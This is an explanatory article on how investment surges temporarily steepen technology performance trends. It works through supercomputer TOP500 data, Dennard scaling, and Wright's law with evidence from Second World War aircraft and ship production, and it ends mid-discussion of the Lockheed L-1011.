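# Historical investment surges that temporarily steepened technology performance trends

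## What an investment surge can do to a performance trend

A performance trend is the path over time of a measured quality of a technology, such as the speed of the fastest computer or the cost of reading a genome. Many of these trends hold a fairly steady pace for decades. Sometimes governments or companies increase their spending on a technology much faster than before for a few years. During such an investment surge, the technology often improves faster, as radar did in the Second World War and optical communication did in the late 1990s. If the faster improvement ends when the spending stops or levels off, the surge steepened the trend only temporarily. Whether it ends depends mostly on what the money was spent on.

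### Slope, growth factor and doubling time

Researchers who study long-run trends usually keep only the records. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, use the points that beat every earlier result in a whole technology, and ignore the separate histories of companies, components and product generations. One product line may flatten with age while a rival's takes the lead, and the line of records runs on through both. Over long periods it comes close to an exponential curve:

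$$Q(t) = Q_0\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

Here $Q$ is performance, $Q_0$ is its value at the starting date $t_0$, and $k$ is a constant that differs between technologies.

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios have equal heights, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A technology that improves by the same percentage every year therefore traces a straight line, and a change in its rate of improvement appears as a bend. On an ordinary chart, the same steady improvement looks flat for years and then rises steeply, so it always seems to have just accelerated.

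The growth factor is one year's performance divided by the previous year's, so 1.5 means 50% growth. In the formula above, it equals $e^k$. The slope of the line on a logarithmic chart is the logarithm of the growth factor, and the doubling time is $\log 2$ divided by that slope. A growth factor of 1.3 doubles performance in 2.6 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, gives each trend as a growth factor, a doubling time and a slope. For instance, AI chips' computing performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

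Technologies improve at very different rates. Rates have been measured directly for only about thirty technologies and range from 3.1% to 65% a year, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018). Singh and colleagues used patent citations to estimate the rest, and their estimates for 1,757 technologies range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a branch of network software. Price trends also vary widely. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while the price of coal had shown no long-term trend in 150 years. An improvement of 40% a year could therefore be a surge in one field and a slowdown in another, so it is more useful to compare a technology's rate with its own earlier rate.

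### Spending times performance per dollar

Suppose a laboratory buys a new supercomputer every year. How fast the machine is depends on the budget and on how much speed a dollar buys:

$$\text{performance} = \text{spending} \times \text{performance per dollar}$$

Because the two quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. On a logarithmic chart the two slopes simply add.

If spending normally grows 10% a year and performance per dollar grows 30%, performance grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.30 = 1.43 each year. Suppose spending then doubles every year for four years and stays flat afterward, while performance per dollar keeps growing 30% a year.

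| Phase | Growth factor of spending | Growth factor of performance per dollar | Growth factor of performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.9 years |
| Surge (four years) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 0.7 years |
| Flat spending afterwards | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.6 years |

Performance rises 46-fold in four years, compared with 4.2-fold at the old pace. The technology itself improves exactly as fast as before, though an observer who saw only the performance figures might well conclude that engineers had found something new. In the last row, buyers spend sixteen times as much each year as they did before the surge, yet their machines improve more slowly than they did then. High spending raises the level of performance, but it adds to the slope of the trend only while spending is still rising.

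The same reasoning applies to the quiet period before a surge, since growing budgets also produced part of the old factor of 1.43. A trend that is straight on a logarithmic chart can depend on an input that cannot grow forever. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), the economist Charles Jones argued that this was true of the American economy. Income per person had grown at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years, but he attributed more than 80% of growth between 1950 and 1993 to rising schooling and a rising share of workers in research. Neither can rise forever, and once they level off, growth should gradually fall toward a lower long-run rate.

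The equation holds by definition, because performance per dollar is performance divided by spending. But the example assumes that the 30% stays the same while budgets grow rapidly, and it may not. A surge can bid up wages and prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI research, corrects for this by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. If budgets double while prices rise by a quarter, buyers get only 1.6 times as much, and the factor of 2.6 in the table falls to about 2.1. Returns can also diminish with size, so a rocket that costs twice as much may not lift twice the load. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) allows for this with a more general formula, in which performance is some function of the money invested and that function shifts upward over time.

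Performance per dollar also grows unevenly in real data. Epoch AI computes it for AI chips by dividing the combined performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. It grew by an average of 49% a year, but by only 6% a year up to mid-2024, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. Two or three years of figures are too few to tell an investment surge from an ordinary product launch.

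### When money raises performance per dollar itself

Besides buying larger machines, spending can pay for research, better tools, or the experience workers gain by making a product repeatedly. Wright's law describes the effect of this experience as a constant percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. What people learn stays useful when the budget shrinks, so a surge can leave performance per dollar higher than it would otherwise have been.

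Could it also leave performance per dollar growing faster for good? In Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the growth rate of a technology depends on research effort $R$ and on the level $A$ that the technology has already reached:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work, which can mean that twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. Jones's best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a stable 35% a year for decades, but by the end a doubling took 18 times the research effort it had taken in the early 1970s. Setting $\lambda$ to 1, Jones derives a $\beta$ of about 0.2 from these figures.

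These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if research effort suddenly doubled and then grew at its old pace from the higher level. The rate of improvement would double at once, fall to one and a half times the old rate after about six years and one and a quarter times after thirteen, and keep sinking toward the old rate. Chip density would end up 32 times higher than without the extra effort. With a $\beta$ of 3, which is Jones's estimate for the American economy as a whole, the final gain would be only about 26%. In both cases, the surge permanently raises the level of performance but not its growth rate. But when improvements get harder to find only slowly, growth takes so long to return to its old pace that someone who checks after five years could easily mistake the surge for a permanent acceleration.

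Singh and colleagues question whether effort matters this much. They cite earlier work in which improvement stayed exponential even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, and they take this as a sign that the trend is independent of effort. Patents measure effort only indirectly, and Jones's series, which tracks the chip companies' research itself, seems the better measure. But even that series doesn't settle the question, because steady improvement alongside steadily growing effort is consistent both with the effort being necessary and with much of it being wasted. Historical surges are useful here because effort suddenly left its smooth path, which makes any response in the technology easier to detect.

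A permanently faster pace is possible in principle if a technology contributes enough to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when the technology gets 1% better. If the elasticity is above one, growth accelerates with no further increase in outside inputs, but if it is below one, growth dies out unless those inputs grow. Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well below one. Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which the condition holds for a while and then fails because of a bottleneck. For example, if a process has two equally costly steps and a new tool makes one of them free, the total cost halves, but the tool can't reduce it any further.

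### What can follow a surge

The natural baseline for judging a surge's effect is the old path, the pre-surge trend line extended past the surge's start. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* distinguishes two departures from such a line, a change in level and a change in slope. Combining these departures with what happens to spending gives five aftermaths.

**Return to the old path.** In the worked example, suppose spending drops back after four years to the level its 10% growth would have reached without the surge. Buyers can then afford only the performance the old path would have offered. Because the chart shows record performance, which cannot fall, it stays flat for about seven years, until the old path reaches the record and the climb resumes.

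A **level shift** is a one-time gain that lasts, after which improvement continues at the old pace. In the example, this happens if spending resumes its 10% growth from the new height. The growth factor then returns to 1.43, on a trend line about eleven times higher than the old one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures such gains by how many years early they arrive. This gain arrives a little under seven years early, which would fall short of the ten years of progress in a single step that the project requires for even a "moderate" discontinuity.

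A surge can **pull forward progress** that would have come later anyway, and improvement then runs slower than its old pace. Flat spending has this effect in the example, where the old path takes 25 years to catch up. It can also happen when companies put a stock of finished inventions to use within a few years and have to wait for new ones.

**Stagnation.** After the surge, spending falls below its earlier trend, or firms close the factories and break up the teams. The performance record set during the surge then remains unbeaten even after the point where the pre-surge trend would have passed it.

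In a **lasting rate change**, the faster pace continues after the surge ends. In the example, performance per dollar would have to keep growing by more than 30% a year once spending growth returned to 10%.

Farmer and Lafond's work offers a starting guess about which of these to expect. They compared two models of the costs of 53 technologies. In one, every shock fades and costs return to a fixed line. In the other, a random walk with drift, shocks add up, so a lucky year lowers all later costs but leaves the average slope unchanged. The random walk gave better forecasts. Slopes did change in their data, but not by enough or often enough to spoil the forecasts. This favors the level shift, though their series are short, often only 15 or 20 points. The series also record unit costs, so the result applies to performance per dollar. Extra performance that came from a bigger budget can disappear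 when the budget shrinks.

The historical cases differ in what the money went into:

- Supercomputers gained speed unusually fast while their owners kept adding processors.
- American factories in the Second World War multiplied their output of aircraft and ships within a few years.
- Wartime radar programs gathered physicists and engineers in a few large laboratories to work on microwaves.
- The Apollo program paid for a Moon rocket whose lifting power went unmatched for decades.
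- Telecom companies in the late 1990s rushed a ready invention, the sending of many colors of light through one fiber, into their networks.
- Chipmakers in the same years brought out new generations of chips at shorter intervals.
- The rising price of bitcoin drew money into chips that do nothing except mine it.
- DNA sequencing became far cheaper after 2007, when laboratories replaced an old method with new ones.
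- AI is in the middle of a surge now, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to slow substantially if investment does not continue.

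## Supercomputers and growth bought through larger machines

For at least fifteen years, supercomputers improved faster than the chips inside them, because each new machine contained more chips than the last. The evidence comes from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers that a small group of researchers has published twice a year since 1993. To enter a machine, its owner has to run Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. The machine's speed in operations per second (flop/s) is the number of arithmetic operations the problem requires, which is given by a formula, divided by the running time. The fastest machine on the first list reached 59.7 gigaflop/s (billion flop/s). Later machines passed one teraflop/s (a trillion), one petaflop/s (a thousand trillion) and one exaflop/s (a million trillion).

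*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, by the list's editors (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), gives two reasons for using Linpack. Far more machines had results for it than for any rival test, and its problem size can be adjusted to suit very different systems. Real scientific programs run slower than Linpack. Winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for such programs, averaged about half the speed of that year's top-ranked machine. But the winners' speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, close to the 1.89 for the top machines' Linpack speed. Linpack therefore overstates how fast the machines are without much distorting how quickly they improve.

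### Faster chips and more of them

Until 2008, the speeds of the first, last and average machines on the TOP500 list all grew by a factor of about 1.91 a year. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would account for a factor of only 1.59, which is a doubling every 18 months. To explain the rest, Strohmaier and colleagues counted the processor sockets, each of which holds one chip, in new machines built from ordinary processors. The average number of sockets in these machines grew 29% a year until 2008 and only 7% a year afterward, while Linpack speed per socket grew 45% a year throughout.

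| | Yearly factor until 2008 | Yearly factor after 2008 | Eleven years at the old pace | Eleven years at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 | 60-fold | 60-fold |
| Sockets per machine | 1.29 | 1.07 | 16-fold | 2-fold |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 | 980-fold | 125-fold |
| Measured growth (last-ranked machine) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 1,230-fold | 124-fold |

The products come very close to the measured growth. Eleven years at the old pace made a supercomputer about 1,000 times faster, and eleven years at the new pace would make it about 100 times faster. Chips contribute the same 60-fold gain in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of chips in a machine.

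The factor of 1.29 measures how quickly machines grew in socket count. Spending on them may have grown much more slowly, because a buyer can fit more sockets into the same budget if each one gets cheaper. The TOP500 does not collect prices, so its data cannot show how much spending grew.

### Government programs and commercial buyers

Governments paid for every machine that has ranked first on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and in the mid-1990s its Department of Energy began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to simulate them instead. ASCI Red, which cost about $50 million, became the first machine above one teraflop/s in 1997 and led the list for more than three years. ASCI White, which cost about $110 million, replaced it at the top in 2000. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on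 Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) found that every top-ranked machine from 1997 to 2018 was faster than Moore's law would have predicted from the leader of 1993.

Japan took the lead in 2002 with the Earth Simulator, a machine for climate and earthquake research that cost roughly $400 million. It was five times as fast as ASCI White, a gain that would have taken about two and a half years at the usual pace. Japan's spending had in effect produced the next few years of progress early, and the Earth Simulator stayed in first place for two and a half years until other machines caught up.

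The most recent programs aimed to reach one exaflop/s. In 2019 the US Department of Energy announced contracts worth more than $500 million for the Aurora machine and about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan. A separate project, with a budget of about $1.8 billion over seven years, paid for software and for research by computer makers. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that the department has since made a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD for two more machines.

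Public money clearly paid for the record-setting machines, but it explains less of the general growth in machine size. Before 2008, the speed of the last-ranked machine grew as quickly as that of the first, and the lower part of the list consists largely of commercial systems. If governments had been the main force, the top of the list should have improved faster than the bottom, which happened only later. Government research may still have helped companies indirectly, for instance by paying for the networks and software that let thousands of ordinary processors work on one problem. The rankings don't show how much of the growth came from this help and how much from the companies' own demand.

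The prices of record-setting supercomputers also rose much more slowly than their speed. Without adjusting for inflation, Frontier cost five to six times as much as ASCI White and is about 270,000 times as fast. This comparison is crude because it covers only two machines and contract prices can include development work. Even so, bigger budgets seem to account for only a small part of the long-term increase in the speed of the fastest machines.

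### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier attributes buyers' slower enlargement of their machines to the end of Dennard scaling, as the trade publication The Next Platform reported from a conference in 2019. For decades, smaller transistors also needed less power, so chipmakers could raise a processor's clock speed without making it hotter. Between about 2005 and 2007, transistors became so small that leaking current overheated the chips, and clock speeds stalled. Chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Doubling the clock speed reliably doubles a program's speed, but doubling the number of cores usually helps less, because most programs don't divide neatly into parallel parts.

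The speed of the last-ranked machine fell below its old trend in June 2008, but the combined speed of all 500 did so only in June 2013. Strohmaier attributes the delay to a difference between two kinds of buyer. Companies care a lot about price and performance, so when new machines became a worse bargain, they bought smaller ones or none. Government centers have fairly stable annual budgets, so if a new machine would not be enough of an improvement, they can save for another year or two and buy a larger one. Their machines supply most of the list's combined speed, so the total stayed on its old trend for five more years.

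Saving for a larger machine raises the growth rate of computing speed only while the time between purchases is getting longer. Suppose a center has the same budget every year and the speed it can buy per dollar grows 45% a year. If it buys a machine every three years, each is 3.0 times as fast as the last, so speed grows 45% a year. If it then waits four years, it has a third more to spend, and the new machine is 5.9 times as fast, which is growth of 56% a year. If it waits five years for the next machine, growth is 52% a year. If it then keeps buying every five years, growth falls back to 45%. Strohmaier (2021), in *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*, also says that buying less often has only a temporary effect. He estimates that the time needed for a 1,000-fold gain lengthened from 11 years to 15 and then to 20.

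A rough calculation suggests that saving up explains much of the difference in growth, but not all of it. If the whole list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year and its last machine by 1.55, the gap between them would widen by a factor of 2.8 in five years. Over the same period, the average age of a listed system doubled, from 7.6 months to more than 15. If the centers' waits also doubled, they could afford machines twice as large, which leaves a factor of 1.4 unexplained. The Next Platform suggests that the spread of accelerators contributed too. These are chips, such as graphics processors, that perform many simple calculations at once, and switching to them also gives a one-time gain.

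The socket counts fit this explanation less well. If new chips had become worse value in 2008, growth in speed per socket should have slowed that year, but it continued at 45% a year because added cores made up for stalled clock speeds. Linpack results may understate the problem, since Linpack divides among many cores much more easily than most commercial software does. A company could have seen a disappointing gain on its own programs from a chip whose Linpack speed had improved as much as usual.

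Electricity is more directly linked to the number of sockets. Once smaller transistors stopped saving enough power, a much faster machine needed much more electricity. Feldman (2017) found in *TOP500 Meanderings* that the largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017. A center that reaches the limit of its building's power supply has to construct a new building or wait for more efficient chips. The recession that began in late 2007 may also have influenced when the slowdown began, but the slowdown lasted long after the recession ended.

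The end of Dennard scaling is therefore a plausible common cause, although the data show more clearly that buyers stopped adding sockets than why they did. The counts also leave out machines with accelerators, including Roadrunner, Tianhe-1A, Titan and Tianhe-2, all of which ranked first between 2008 and 2013, so the counts can't show whether centers saved up for those machines. The best evidence for delayed purchases is that the machines on the list grew older and the list became more top-heavy at the same time, as Strohmaier's explanation predicts.

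### The list in November 2026

Both tendencies have since become much stronger. Until 2012, a typical edition had about 190 new systems out of 500. The November 2026 edition had only 27, the fewest ever, and its ten fastest systems were the same as in June, according to TOP500 (2026). The table compares that edition with earlier ones, using the totals and entry level from *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report (翁, 2026).

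| | June 1993 | June 2021 | November 2026 | Yearly factor since 2021 | Yearly factor since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 442 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| 500th machine | 0.42 gigaflop/s | 1.52 petaflop/s | 2.86 petaflop/s | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| All 500 together | 1.17 teraflop/s | 2.8 exaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.43 | 1.64 |

Over the 33 years, the performance of the 500th-ranked machine has grown by a factor of almost exactly 1.59 a year, the rate of Moore's law. In 2008 it was about fifteen times faster than that rate would have made it, but nearly all of this lead is now gone. The top-ranked machine is still about seven times faster than the same rate would have made it. Some of the slow growth at the bottom of the list reflects old machines that nobody has replaced, so the factor of 1.12 probably understates how much chips have improved.

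The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, is an example of growth without more processors. It has about 45,000 processors and no accelerators. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led in 2021, has about 159,000 processors and is a fifth as fast. LineShine uses more power, though, at 42 megawatts compared with Fugaku's 30, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

Public buyers now dominate the top of the list more than they did before 2008. The five machines that exceed an exaflop/s are all publicly funded and together supply 38% of the list's total speed. Companies own only three of the top ten machines; the Italian energy company Eni owns two and Microsoft owns one.

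The Top500 list no longer covers most of the world's large computers. Some public owners, including Chinese national laboratories and a large center at the University of Illinois, have long declined to submit results, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. Private AI clusters are a far larger gap today. Their owners have little reason to take part, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, describes running the Linpack benchmark as a distraction for them. AI data centers are also absorbing the new hardware, as Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

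翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI chips equal more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. Microsoft's listed machine, Eagle, reached 561 petaflop/s with 14,400 H100s. At the same speed per chip, 15 million would reach nearly 600 exaflop/s, about thirty times the combined speed of the list. The real Linpack figure would probably be lower, because such estimates compare chips on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, while Linpack requires 64-bit precision, at which many newer AI chips are relatively slow.

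For the same reason, Linpack understates the performance of the few AI clusters that do appear. CHIE-4, a cluster owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, ranked 21st in June 2026 with 0.135 exaflop/s. On a related test that allows lower precision, it reached 3.3 exaflop/s, 24 times as much, and ranked seventh. LineShine scored only 3.6 times as high on that test as on Linpack.

These omissions limit what anyone can infer from the slow growth since 2021, which describes the machines that laboratories and some companies buy for science and engineering. The TOP500's organizers think that growth has moved to AI data centers, where owners are again buying much larger systems. Most of the current investment surge in computing would therefore barely affect the list, even if it made the largest machines grow faster than they ever did before 2008.

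## Cumulative production, Wright's law and wartime manufacturing

Before 2008, supercomputer owners gained extra speed by putting more chips into each machine. An investment surge can also pay for many copies of one product, and factories usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. The United States built more than 300,000 aircraft during the Second World War, and by the end of the war most models took far less labor to build than the first examples had. Economists still disagree about how much of that improvement came from practice and how much of it lasted after the war.

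### Wright's law

The engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936, in a paper called *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, recounts that Wright saw the labor, materials and overhead for one airplane decline with the number a factory had already made. The usual formula is

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a unit when cumulative production reaches $Q$, and $C_0$ is the cost at some earlier total $Q_0$. Each doubling of $Q$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$, so the learning rate is $1 - 2^{-b}$. An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, the figure that engineers took from Wright's work as typical of aircraft. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope $-b$.

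Under Wright's law, unit cost falls as cumulative production grows, however long that takes, so a surge in orders should make cost fall faster. Suppose a factory with a 20% learning rate has made 1,000 units at 100 a year, and new orders then raise its output to 1,000 a year for four years.

| | Total made by year 4 | Fall in cost, years 1–4 | Total made by year 8 | Fall in cost, years 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
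| No surge | 1,400 | 10.3% | 1,800 | 7.8% |
| Surge, then 100 a year again | 5,000 | 40.4% | 5,400 | 2.4% |
| Surge, then still 1,000 a year | 5,000 | 40.4% | 9,000 | 17.2% |

Output during the four-year surge equals 40 years of ordinary production. Cost falls 20% in the first year of the surge but only 7% in the fourth, because each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as many units as the one before. Once output returns to 100 units a year, the next doubling takes 50 years.

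The factory keeps its cost reduction after the surge, but some of that reduction would have come later anyway. At the end of the surge, its unit cost is 34% lower than it would have been without one. After another 36 years at the old rate of production, it is 16% lower. If output had been growing all along, the gap would shrink faster, because ordinary production would soon far exceed the extra units made during the surge.

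### Why ordinary data cannot test the law

Few products go through a surge like that. Sales usually grow by a fairly steady percentage, and cumulative production then grows by about the same percentage. If $Q$ is proportional to $e^{gt}$, Wright's law gives

$$C \propto Q^{-b} \propto e^{-bgt}$$

which is a steady percentage decline with time. The argument also runs backward. If cost falls at a rate $m$ for reasons that have nothing to do with production, an analyst who plots it against cumulative production will get a good fit with an exponent of $b = m/g$. For example, a product whose output grows 10% a year and whose cost falls 3% a year fits a 20% learning rate almost perfectly, whether or not anyone learned anything from making it. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

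Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found the same problem in real data. They fitted several rules to the early part of the data series for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and measured each rule's error in forecasting the rest. Wright's law did best, but an exponential decline with time came close. Forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Cumulative production had risen roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the Wright exponents matched $m/g$ closely, as Sahal's argument implies.

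Ordinary fluctuations in sales do little to distinguish Wright's law from a time trend. Cumulative production smooths them out, so it looks even more like a steady exponential than yearly output does. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law can clearly outperform a time trend only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal.

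Cheaper products also sell more, so production and cost can appear linked by learning even when there is none. Suppose outside inventions make a product 5% cheaper every year, demand would grow 5% a year at a constant price, and every 1% cut in price adds 1% to sales. Output would then grow about 10% a year, and the estimated learning rate would be 29%, although the true rate is zero. The economist William Nordhaus made this criticism in 2014, and it matters to anyone considering paying for a surge. A government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it early if production causes the fall in cost, but it would do better to wait if the cost would fall anyway.

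### American war production as a test

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the Second World War to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. American defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and military need drove the orders more than low prices did. In March 1942 the War Production Board cut its criteria for placing contracts from twelve to three, putting speed of delivery first and dropping price. Output then leveled off and fell, so it did not follow the smooth exponential path that makes the two effects indistinguishable.

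Ford began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car kept falling more or less continuously. Those hours form a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. This suggests that the savings did not come from running the factory at high volume, since they should then have shrunk when volume fell.

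Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data:

- Monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series: 124 for aircraft, mostly one model at one plant, five for types of ship and 23 for products made by Ford.
- An early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, mostly from between August 1942 and August 1945. Greenwald found these in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives.
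- Monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches, from January 1942 to August 1945.

To each set they fitted an equation for the change in cost from one date to the next:

$$\Delta \log C = -a - b\,\Delta \log Q + \gamma\,\Delta \log q$$

The constant $a$ is the time trend, the monthly fall in cost that occurs regardless of how much is produced. The exponent $b$ comes from Wright's law, and $\gamma$ measures the effect of the current month's output $q$. This last effect was negligible, which left experience and time as the possible explanations for the fall in cost.

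| | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of fall due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 6.6% | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version of the study by Lafond and colleagues, reports that the two effects contributed "in roughly similar proportions". Experience lowered costs, but by less than a simple Wright curve would suggest. Such a curve, fitted to the contract prices, predicts that a fivefold rise in cumulative production would cut cost by 26%, while the estimate that allows for time gives 16%.

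Of the three data sets, the labor figures support the result best, because their experience effect held up in every check. In the contract prices, the effect disappears when the analysis gives each branch of the War Department its own time trend, though the margin of error is wide enough to include the original estimate. That analysis also leaves out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods at rising prices. The government often used Wright's law to negotiate aircraft contracts, so some contract prices may have followed the curve because officials expected them to, a problem that doesn't affect the records of hours worked.

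Nobody knows exactly how much of each product American factories had made before the war, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it. For aircraft, their estimate was about a fifth of wartime production. Other assumptions often give more weight to the time trend, but its share stays below about 70% unless they are implausible.

The time trend is best understood as all the improvement that came with the passage of time, much of which the war itself may have caused. These shares therefore don't show that half of the improvement would have happened without the war. In the labor data, the time trend alone lowered hours by more than 2% a month, or over 20% a year, far above the few percent a year that is usual in manufacturing. Such a fast trend probably includes other effects of the surge, such as new machinery, wartime research contracts and methods that firms copied from one another. Lafond and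 colleagues found no consistent effect of total war production on the cost of individual products, but total production is a crude measure of what firms learned from one another. They also had no monthly figures for research on each product.

### Pressure, machinery and quality

Most of the series in the labor data come from aircraft plants, and *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) gives a reason to interpret them cautiously. Battlefield needs may have determined how many bombers were built, but officials chose which factories built them and favored those they expected to deliver quickly. The production lines with the largest cumulative output in May 1945 had already been more productive 16 months earlier. Some of the apparent learning therefore reflects better factories getting more orders.

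To get around this, Ilzetzki used shifts in military strategy. When generals wanted more bombers, orders rose at every bomber plant, efficient or not. So Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft, then tracked the line's productivity. A 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. This figure is close to Wright's exponent of 0.32, although it measures the response to current orders rather than to accumulated units. The two effects are hard to separate in the data because lines with more orders also built up more experience.

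The response was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already short of capacity at the start of the war. Factories with idle machines could use them to meet new orders, but plants at capacity had to find better methods. They moved from nearly handmade aircraft to production lines with interchangeable parts, sent work out to subcontractors and tried to keep workers from staying home or quitting. Longer running hours don't explain the gains, because the typical plant used its capital most intensively in late 1942 and eased off during 1943, as productivity surged.

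If pressure matters this much, a buyer cannot count on Wright's law to work the same way at every scale of production. A half-empty factory may improve less from an order of a thousand units than a full one would. Improvement should also slow when orders fall, because producers then lack a reason to look for better methods. Kazuhiro Mishina's study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle fits this account. According to Lafond and colleagues, Mishina found that the plant's productivity leveled off once Boeing cut output there, and concluded that accumulated experience had not caused the earlier gains. The Ford armored car and the wider data showed a different pattern.

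Labor hours are also an incomplete measure of cost. The best-known case of wartime learning after aircraft is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built by the thousand. A classic 1965 study attributed the steep fall in hours per ship to experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, returned to the wartime records and added data on the yards' equipment and the ships' quality. Including the equipment data changed the estimates of learning, and Lafond and colleagues describe the result as showing that most of the gain in labor productivity came from additional capital. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by sacrificing quality, and hours saved by hurried work look the same on a learning curve as hours saved by learning.

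Aircraft figures need similar caution because some of the fall in labor hours may reflect a simpler job. Before the war, manufacturers built most planes to a customer's detailed specifications. During the war, they built standardized models that military centers later modified, and the factory records leave out the work done at those centers. The additional capital may also help explain why labor hours in Lafond and colleagues' data fell so much faster than unit costs. The other likely reason is that aircraft, which improved unusually quickly, dominate the labor data but not the rest.

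The size of the productivity gain depends on how output is measured. Ilzetzki finds that hours worked and factory floor space in the aircraft industry each grew about 2.5-fold after January 1942, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold, which implies a productivity gain of around 35%. Measured by aircraft weight, the usual way to allow for bigger and more complex planes, the gain was roughly 250%.

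### Losing know-how

Wright's law counts a unit made forty years ago the same as one made last month. Under the alternative, which economists call organizational forgetting, a firm's useful experience shrinks as workers leave and teams break up, unless new production replaces it.

Even slow forgetting makes the cost reduction from a surge temporary rather than permanent. Suppose the factory in the worked example loses 10% of its experience each year. At 100 units a year, its experience levels off at 1,000 units, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. Four years at 1,000 units a year then cut its cost by 36%. When output drops back, cost rises by about 10% over the next four years and continues to rise slowly toward its level before the surge.

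Estimates of the rate of forgetting in wartime shipyards have fallen a long way. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience a month, according to the blog essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At that rate, a yard that stood idle for a year would keep less than a seventh of its experience. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records to account for changes in the mix of ships and found much smaller rates, which "may well be zero".

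Forgetting is hard to detect in smooth military production because, as Benkard notes, a 20% learning rate with no forgetting can fit the same figures as a 25% rate with some. Benkard therefore studied a civilian airliner, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, whose yearly output varied between 4 and 42 planes. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th, in the fifth year of production, the labor per plane had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose to a second peak in 1980, by which time output had recovered.

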